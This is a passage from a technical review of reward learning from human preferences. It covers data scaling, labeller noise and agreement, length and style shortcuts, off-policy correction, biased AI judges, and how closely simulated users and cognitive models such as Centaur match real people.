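A reward model has to score individual answers to any prompt, so it must learn far more than 129 scores. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the true reward of the answers picked. The gain over an average answer grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before.

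Their argument for this shape is simple:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The learner knows nothing about any other answer, so it can only expect those to be average.
2. The most it can gain is therefore the advantage of the best answer among those it has seen.
3. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, the expected advantage of the best is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

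A second limit depends on how far the trained model may move from the original. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help once that limit is the lower of the two.

The labels came from a large reward model with 70 billion parameters, so this experiment has a known true reward but no people. In one set of runs the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noise-free labels, and the curve had much the same shape. The returns from extra data therefore diminish even when the human model is correct. A learning curve that flattens out is not evidence of biased labellers. (The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the larger datasets were more varied as well as bigger.)

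With real votes, the kind of label can matter more than the number of labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on 155,577 Arena votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding answers labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checkers. Its average loss was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from giving each answer a 50% chance.

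They then gave each vote a weight and repeatedly adjusted the weights to reduce the loss on 6,796 separate comparisons from the same technical subjects. Retraining on the same votes with the new weights reduced the test loss to 0.557. Much of the original error therefore came from which votes the model learned from and how much it relied on each, rather than from a shortage of votes. But finding the weights required those 6,796 relevant comparisons. When Driss and colleagues varied how they used such comparisons, the best results for every total they tested came from using 250 to set the weights and adding the rest to the training data.

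They also compared 45,000 human votes with 110,000 labels from an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash. The human votes produced the better reward model, and adding the AI labels didn't help until the learner used learned weights to discount bad labels. The mixture then beat either source alone.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger effort to improve both the quality and quantity of its data. The developers collected 40 million comparisons and used human checks and AI judges to select 26 million of them for training. The resulting reward models did well on seven benchmarks, but quality and quantity changed together, so those scores don't show which mattered more.

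### How often labellers agree

Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to compare answers from HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences. The participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's creators had agreed with its labellers 63% of the time.

These figures imply a lot of noise. If every pair has one right answer and each labeller independently picks it with the same probability, agreement of 63% means each labeller is right about 75% of the time, and agreement of 56.1% means about 67%. More labels would average out errors of this kind.

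They wouldn't remove disagreement between people who want different things. Wu cites earlier work that found preferences diverged for systematic reasons in over 30% of examples. A Bradley–Terry learner fits a single reward to everyone. Agreement rates don't measure how much of the disagreement is noise.

Wu also tested how well people remember their choices. After each comparison, participants explained their choice while looking at the answer they had picked. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed them the other answer instead. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details of an answer they had rejected. This suggests that asking labellers for their reasons is a poor way to check labels. The experiment doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because the swaps happened after participants had chosen.

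To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu flipped some of the HH-RLHF labels at random and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when 16% of labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were flipped for one with 2 billion.

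Accuracy holds up because random flips can shrink a majority without reversing it. If 95% of labellers prefer A to B, flipping 16% of the labels at random reduces A's share to about 80%. A still has the majority, but the log odds fall from 2.9 to 1.4.

Errors on close pairs did much more damage. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the reward model lost almost all its signal, but when he flipped the 30% with the largest gaps, it kept most of it. The test made every label on those close pairs wrong. Real labellers are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, but even if they couldn't see a difference, they would still be right about half the time.

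### Length, format and other surface cues

Labellers may also share a preference for certain surface features, such as length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that labellers chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. If the answers were otherwise equally good, this preference would add 0.24 to 0.53 to the log odds of choosing the longer one.

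This is about as strong as the larger habit in the earlier labelling example. For a single pair of answers, roughly 15 to 70 labels would bring sampling error below a bias of that size. The true bias may be smaller, since longer answers are sometimes better for containing more.

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, separates the two by rewriting each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer can then appear in a plainer or a fancier style than the incorrect one. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 9 billion parameters on a standard preference dataset and got these accuracies, before and after reweighting the training data:

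| Style of the correct answer | Original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Same as the incorrect answer | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Shorter or less formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |

When style favored the wrong answer, the original model did worse than guessing. The reweighting estimated how each training pair affected performance on these three groups, then gave more weight to pairs that reduced the reliance on style. It used the same comparisons and no new labels, so a shortage of data can't explain all of the original error.

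Accuracy rose by 14.2 points in the last row and fell by 14.0 in the first, so the learner became less biased but its overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, which may make the result look better than it is. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

A reward model can learn to favour length even if labellers don't care about it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, call features such as length, an agreeable tone and flattery "shortcuts" when they correlate with the preferred answer in training but aren't the reason for the preference. The reward model is less accurate on answers where that correlation no longer holds.

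If the better answer is the longer one in every training pair, no number of comparisons can show whether labellers want quality or length. This is a case of partial identifiability. If the shorter answer is better in 5% of pairs, enough data can show which they want, but only those pairs separate the two explanations, and a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain just 500 of them.

Ye and colleagues make the reward model rely less on suspected shortcuts by penalising the reward's correlation with them, and report better accuracy on unfamiliar data. Designers have to decide which features to penalise. Penalising length, for example, would be a mistake if people do want more detail.

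Noisy labels can also make a reward model rely more on surface cues. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were flipped at random. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information, so the preference for length must have come from the network or the way it was trained.

### Answers unlike the training data

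Developers usually collect comparisons of a language model's early answers, train a reward model on them, and then train the language model to get higher scores. As the language model changes, it produces answers that are rare or absent in the comparisons. This can happen even when the dataset is large. The reward model becomes less accurate on these new answers, and scores can keep rising while people's opinion of the answers gets worse.

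Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that this error can remain even with unlimited comparisons of early answers. They assume that the reward model isn't flexible enough to represent people's reward exactly. Training therefore finds the approximation that works best for early answers, which generally isn't the best one for later answers. With a perfectly flexible reward model, more data would eventually remove the error as long as the early language model sometimes produced every kind of answer, but answers that were rare at first might require an enormous number of comparisons.

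Their correction gives more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the current language model:

weight = (π_new(A)·π_new(B)) / (π_old(A)·π_old(B))

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the early and current models would write each answer. If the current model is three times as likely as the early one to write each of the two answers, the comparison gets a weight of 9. This weighting removes the compromise in favour of early answers and requires no new labels. In Ackermann and colleagues' tests on summaries and chatbot answers, it gave better results than standard training.

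Weighting comparisons unequally increases sampling error, because a few comparisons with large weights can dominate. The upper bound on the error is proportional to the largest weight and falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 9, it takes 81 times as many comparisons to get the same bound as with equal weights. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound describes the worst case. Learners can also make the weights more equal, which reduces the sampling error but brings back some of the bias.

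### Biased AI judges and scarce human labels

AI judges, language models that choose between two answers, are much cheaper than people but have biases of their own. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that they tend to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length, and whether they come from the judge's own model family. It proposes correcting the judge's stated confidence for many groups of comparisons at once, so that, for example, the judge isn't overconfident about answers from its own family.

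Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the reward and the judge's bias together:

human log odds = X·θ

judge log odds = X·θ + W·a

X describes how the two answers differ, and θ contains the reward weights. W describes features that sway the judge, and a sets how strongly. Human labels depend only on θ, so they help the learner separate the reward from the judge's bias. The judge's labels then add information about both.

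If a judge likes long answers and the longer answer is also the better one, the judge's choice gives little evidence of whether length or quality decided it. A learner that selects comparisons because they look informative may pick many such comparisons, and biases that cancel out over ordinary comparisons may not cancel out over the ones it selects. Du and colleagues' method, NAOD, selects comparisons that are informative about the reward after allowing for the judge's bias, and prioritises the parts of the reward that would change the language model's behaviour.

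The expected loss from acting on the estimate is approximately

Φ/n + C/m

The first term is sampling error, which falls as the number of new judge labels, n, grows, provided that human labels increase in proportion. The second comes from errors in W, which the learner must estimate from m earlier comparisons that have both human and judge labels. In one simulation with as many human labels as judge labels, Φ was 1.02 and C was 0.26. With those values, the two terms are equal when m is about a quarter of n. Doubling the earlier comparisons helps more than doubling the new labels when m is below that level, and less when m is above it.

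Under the formula's assumptions, the learner can eventually describe the judge's bias correctly, so misspecification becomes a kind of sampling error that more earlier comparisons reduce. If the judge had a bias that W couldn't represent, part of the error would remain however large n and m became.

A poor estimate of W can make NAOD perform worse than a simpler method that ignores the bias when selecting comparisons. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, the simpler method did better when m was small, the two were about equal when m was 960, and NAOD did better by the time m reached 1,920.

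Du and colleagues then tested the methods on Arena data with 17 AI judges, using 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The table shows averages over all these budgets:

| Method | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| New human labels only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Human and judge labels, random comparisons | 4.88 | 58.22% |
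| Same, selected without allowing for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Same, selected by NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

There were so few human labels that, because of sampling error, using them alone was worse than keeping the starting estimate. Adding biased labels and modelling their bias cut regret by almost three-quarters, even when comparisons were chosen at random. NAOD cut regret further, but its advantage over the simpler selection method shrank as the number of judge labels grew.

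The differences in accuracy are much smaller. NAOD predicted human votes only 1.4 percentage points more accurately than using the new human labels alone. Human labels were also less scarce than the budgets suggest, because the learner had already used 8,575 comparisons with both kinds of label to work out W. A project with only 512 human labels couldn't have worked out W this way.

The regret figures depend on a reference reward that Du and colleagues fitted to other human votes. If Arena voters favour long answers, the reference reward scores them higher too, and a method that learned to ignore length would have higher regret.

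## How well simulated people stand in for real ones

Chan and colleagues simulated people because an experimenter can't assign a real person a bias or directly observe their true reward. But they had to invent the simulated behaviour, so their findings apply to real people only to the extent that real people make similar errors.

There are four tests that a simulated person might pass:

- **Error rate.** The simulated person makes mistakes as often as real people do.
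- **Error pattern.** The mistakes happen in the same situations and go in the same direction.
- **Method ranking.** Learning methods come out in the same order with simulated data as with human data.
- **Reward error.** The learner ends up as far from the true reward with simulated data as with human data.

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the next. Suppose people compare 100 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs the worse answer is longer, and people pick it 60% of the time. They always get the other 80 right, so their overall error rate is 12%. A simulated labeller with a 12% chance of error on every pair has the same error rate but a different pattern of errors. If researchers collect five labels per pair and go with the majority, the simulated majority is wrong on about 1 of the 100 pairs and the human majority on about 14. As the number of labels per pair grows, the simulated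 figure falls toward 0 and the human figure rises toward 20.

Even if simulated people make the same pattern of errors as real people, learning methods may rank differently on simulated and human data. Researchers can only check the pattern in situations where they have recorded people, and a method may be sensitive to something they didn't check, such as how long people pause. The reward error can also differ when the ranking is the same. If two methods have regrets of 0.30 and 0.40 with human data but 0.03 and 0.04 with simulated data, researchers using the simulation would choose the right method but underestimate the error tenfold.

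A correct ranking of methods is enough for choosing between them, but comparing misspecification with sampling error also requires getting the size of the reward error right.

### Error rates

Researchers can easily match a simulated person's error rate to a real person's by adding random mistakes. B-Pref, for example, includes a labeller with a fixed 10% error rate. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), by Dubois, Li and colleagues, replaced crowdworkers with language models in research on training chatbots. Its simulated annotators agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a single human annotator. When the simulated labels were used for training, a quarter of them were also flipped at random to make the annotators as inconsistent as people.

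Later studies tested language models that pose as users for a whole conversation. Many of these studies use τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an AI agent has to change a flight or return an order while a second language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

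The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model, and the agent's success rate on the 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Patterns of errors

Seshadri and colleagues also selected 18 retail tasks for a comparison with people, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer to tasks where it had succeeded in all five. This selection set the average success rate with the simulator at 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, which looks like a good match.

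The match was much worse when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had succeeded with the simulator. On tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Across the six groups, the average gap between the simulated and real success rates was 15.1 percentage points.

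Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks, because an agent can fail five times in a row partly through bad luck. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, an agent that had failed a task five times would still succeed on about one in seven further tries. The average gap would then be about 9 points even if people behaved exactly like the simulator. But bad luck doesn't easily explain the 39.0%.

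Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulated customers tend to give all their details at once and rarely complain, which makes the agent's job easier.

The researchers combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four covered behaviour in the conversation, one covered the agent's success rates on easier and harder tasks, and one covered the customer's ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. It came close to people on the agent's success rates (88.1, against 91.9 for people) but not on communication style (45.1, against 87.4), so a simulator can lead to similar success rates while behaving very differently from people.

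Fixing one difference between simulators and people can make others worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people differ from simulators and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators either, except within OpenAI's GPT series. A possible reason is that developers train these models to act like helpful assistants, not like customers. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report the general finding in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

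### Predicting choices and generating them

Another approach is to train a language model on records of what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from a transcript of the experiment up to that point.

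For people whose data were not in its training set, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice they made, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models and 56% for the language model it was built from. (These percentages are converted from average log probabilities.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also predicted choices well in some experiments unlike those it was trained on, including one on logical reasoning.

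Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person and then test them on more choices by the same person. In this comparison, the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur was also tested on new people, but it could use each person's earlier choices in the transcript to adapt its predictions.

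Their main objection is that a model can predict people well without being able to act like them. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The better machine becomes the worse one after 50 choices, and the person notices and switches after 53. A model that assigns a 95% probability to the person repeating their last choice is badly wrong only once, and gives the person's choices a typical probability of 92%. But when the same model plays the game, it switches at random about once every 20 choices, regardless of which machine is better.

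Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play three such games, feeding its own choices back to it. In the slot-machine game, where the benchmark was a simple learning rule rather than people, Centaur adapted only weakly to the change and in some runs never switched. The language model it was built from predicted choices less well but adapted better. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where players work out a hidden rule that changes without warning, Centaur, which had not been trained on the test, made far more errors than people.

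Binz and colleagues had reported success on the third game, the horizon task. Players choose between two machines either once or six times, and people explore more when they have more choices left. In their test, Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur's play the way it affects people's, and that its choices did not improve over the six rounds as people's do. The two sets of results may both be correct, because the papers measured different things, but they support different conclusions about whether Centaur explores like a person. Similar average earnings aren't enough to show that it does, because a player can earn the same amount while exploring at the wrong times.

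Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the task instructions. They took the four tasks on which it had best predicted people's choices and either deleted the instructions or told it always to answer "J". It still outperformed the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the person's previous choices, it outperformed them on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues rather than on understanding the task.

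That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. People's previous choices are a good predictor of their next one, so a model can predict well without instructions and still use them when they are available. Centaur did predict significantly better with the full text. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says that four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not respond to the magazine's questions.

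Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers doesn't show that a system reaches them as people do. For testing reward learning, the simulator just has to behave as people do, so how it reaches its answers matters only when researchers use it in situations where they have no human data. A model that matches people's answers through a different process is more likely to fail there.

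*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes several successors to Centaur. Some are trained on surveys or social media as well as experiments. Another, GeCCo, uses a language model to write psychological models as short programs, and these programs matched or beat Centaur. Such programs could be useful in reward learning because a researcher can read the assumed bias and change it.

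### Scoring behaviour in new situations

A simulated person who makes one unusual choice may end up in a situation that no real person in the data ever faced. *mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual prediction test hides this problem because it returns the model to the human's history after every choice, so early mistakes can't build up.

Researchers turned 25 psychology tasks into interactive games for language models. To judge behaviour that no person had produced, they trained a separate neural network on human data for each task, then used it to estimate how likely a person would be to make each of the language model's choices. The networks predicted new people's choices with an average accuracy 37.6 percentage points above chance. However, their estimates for situations that people rarely reach are extrapolations, which nobody can check without more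 human data.

A simulated person can also get a higher likelihood score than real people by being more predictable. If people choose A 80% of the time, the choices of a simulated person who always chooses A have a typical probability of 80%. Real people's choices have a typical probability of only 61%, because a fifth of them are the less likely option. Cao and colleagues report other measures alongside the likelihood, and found that giving language models a memory raised their scores mainly by making their choices more predictable, not more human-like.

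A simulator whose labellers are too consistent would be a poor guide to reward learning, because it would make sampling error look smaller than it is.

### Rankings of learning methods

The best-known comparison of human and simulated demonstrations is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021). In adversarial imitation learning, one network controls a robot and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The robot is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's. Orsini and colleagues tested more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents. Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, had demonstrations from both people and a trained agent.

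The best design depended on who gave the demonstrations. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move came from the demonstrator, these two formulas for the robot's reward came out in opposite orders:

| Robot's reward | Better with demonstrations from |
|---|---|
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | A trained agent |
| −ln(1 − D) | People |

Giving the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the resulting states usually helped when the demonstrations came from a trained agent but hurt when they came from people. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and more protection against overfitting.

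Orsini and colleagues suggest why the formulas' ranking reversed. With an ideal discriminator, the first formula gives an infinite penalty for going anywhere the demonstrator never went, while the second gives a limited one. If a robot spends 1% of its time in such places and otherwise behaves exactly like the demonstrator, its penalty under the second formula is only about 0.0035 out of a possible 0.69. A limited penalty is an advantage when exact imitation is impossible, as it may be with people who stop to think before they act.

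Part of the difference may come from how the study collected its data. People could end a demonstration when they thought they had finished, but the robot had to continue for 200 steps. Some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed. With only two tasks, it is hard to separate the effects of these details from general differences between people and trained agents. The study also measured the robot's performance, not the accuracy of an inferred reward.

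Skalse and Abate cite the study as evidence that human data differ from data generated by the standard human models. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the simulated demonstrators were trained agents, and nobody designed them to have human biases.

The order also changed in Milli and Dragan's experiment, where assuming that people were teaching helped with simulated teachers but not with real ones.

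Simulated and human rankings have matched more closely when language models judge chatbots. In AlpacaFarm, the order of training methods found with simulated annotators had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the order found using people. The methods differed considerably in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so the result doesn't show that simulated annotators could distinguish two methods of nearly equal quality.

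Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, compared simulated users with 107 people who had 909 conversations with nine AI assistants. The people either worked on a maths problem with a tutor or wrote a document. Afterwards they rated the assistant. A language model rated the assistants' conversations with simulated users, and the researchers correlated the two sets of ratings:

| Simulated user | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
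|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt with reasoning | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Best version with a profile of the person | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The profiles described what the person knew or wanted and how they wrote and interacted. Describing only how the person interacted worked better than the full profile in maths tutoring, but the full profile worked best in document writing. Describing only the person's writing style helped little in either task, so a more realistic imitation doesn't necessarily produce better rankings.

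These correlations probably overstate how well the simulators match real people. Each point is the average rating of one assistant on one difficulty level or type of document. When people and simulators both give lower ratings on hard problems, the correlation rises even if they disagree about which assistant is best. Dou and colleagues also extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce. Someone testing a new assistant would have to use profiles of people who had never talked to it.

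Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### The size of the reward error

In early work on learning from comparisons, Christiano and colleagues came close to testing how well simulated people stand in for real ones. They trained simulated robots with 700 labels from people, and separately with 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated labels that always followed the official reward. Human labels ranged from about half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones.

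If human labels are half as efficient, doubling their number might still not make up the difference, because people may not just be noisier. Christiano and colleagues used only one number of human labels per task, so they couldn't tell whether the disadvantage would shrink with more. On the game Q*bert, the learner failed to get past the first level with human labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of that game are confusing, and more labels of the same kind might not solve that problem.

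In a few tasks, human labels worked better than simulated ones. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which helped the learner discover how to pass them. Their labels departed from the official reward, so a measure of reward error would have counted them as mistakes.

The official reward can also be a poor measure of what people want. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 70.6% of conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. A simulated user who pursues the official reward perfectly would not show these disagreements, so a reward learned from that user would look more accurate than it is.

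AlpacaFarm is one of the few papers to test whether a simulation reproduces the effects of reward error. With human labels, training a chatbot for too long raised its reward score but made its answers worse. The same thing happened with AlpacaFarm's varied and noisy simulated annotators. It did not happen with a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator, so researchers using only that annotator would have missed the problem.

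A direct test would give real and simulated people the same known reward and the same questions, then measure the error in the reward inferred from each group's answers at several dataset sizes. If the gap between the two errors closed as the data grew, the simulation would have the wrong amount of noise; if the gap remained, it would have the wrong bias. None of these studies includes such a test, and neither does Hong and colleagues' experiment with a policy cloned from ten players.

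### What standard simulations leave out

Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person one bias, but people have several. If two habits each shift the log odds of a choice by 0.5 in either direction, one alone gives a squared bias of 0.25. Together they give 1 if they push the same way and 0 if they push in opposite directions. When the directions are unrelated, the average is 0.5, so simulating one habit at a time makes misspecification look smaller than it is. A mixture is also harder to model. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias is often enough, even at the wrong strength, but this is less useful if the learner has to identify several types at once. However, some of their single biases were very strong, which may exaggerate the harm.

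Biases can also change with the task. Cao and colleagues note that the same person may behave differently under different incentives or with more time to think. If a simulated person's bias is fixed, a human model fitted on one task remains correct on the next, which makes calibration look too easy and misspecification look too small. In a single dataset that mixes tasks, a fixed bias could instead make misspecification look too large, because real biases that point in different directions on different tasks may partly cancel.

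Fatigue probably makes misspecification worse too, so simulations that leave it out probably understate the error. Suppose a labeller has β = 1 for the first half of a session and β = 0.5 for the second, while the learner assumes β = 1 throughout. With unlimited labels, the learner estimates a true reward gap of 1 as 0.74 and a gap of 3 as 2.04. Most of this is a harmless change of scale, but the larger gap shrinks proportionally more. The error would be greater if tired people fell back on a habit, such as choosing the longer answer. Longer sessions would then increase the bias while reducing sampling error.

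A simulation that ignores differences between people can make reward error look larger or smaller than it is. If all the simulated labellers share a habit, such as favouring the first answer, it never averages out. If half of real labellers favoured the first answer and half the second, the two habits would nearly cancel, so a simulation with identical labellers would make misspecification look much larger than it is. But if people want different things, a single reward can't represent them all, and a simulation with one true reward leaves out that error.

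A simulator may also resemble some groups more than others. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of SAE speakers and 33.4% of AAVE speakers, although only 22 AAVE speakers were that old. Both groups did the same tasks, so the choice of tasks can't easily explain the difference. Checking a simulator only against SAE speakers would understate its errors for AAVE speakers.
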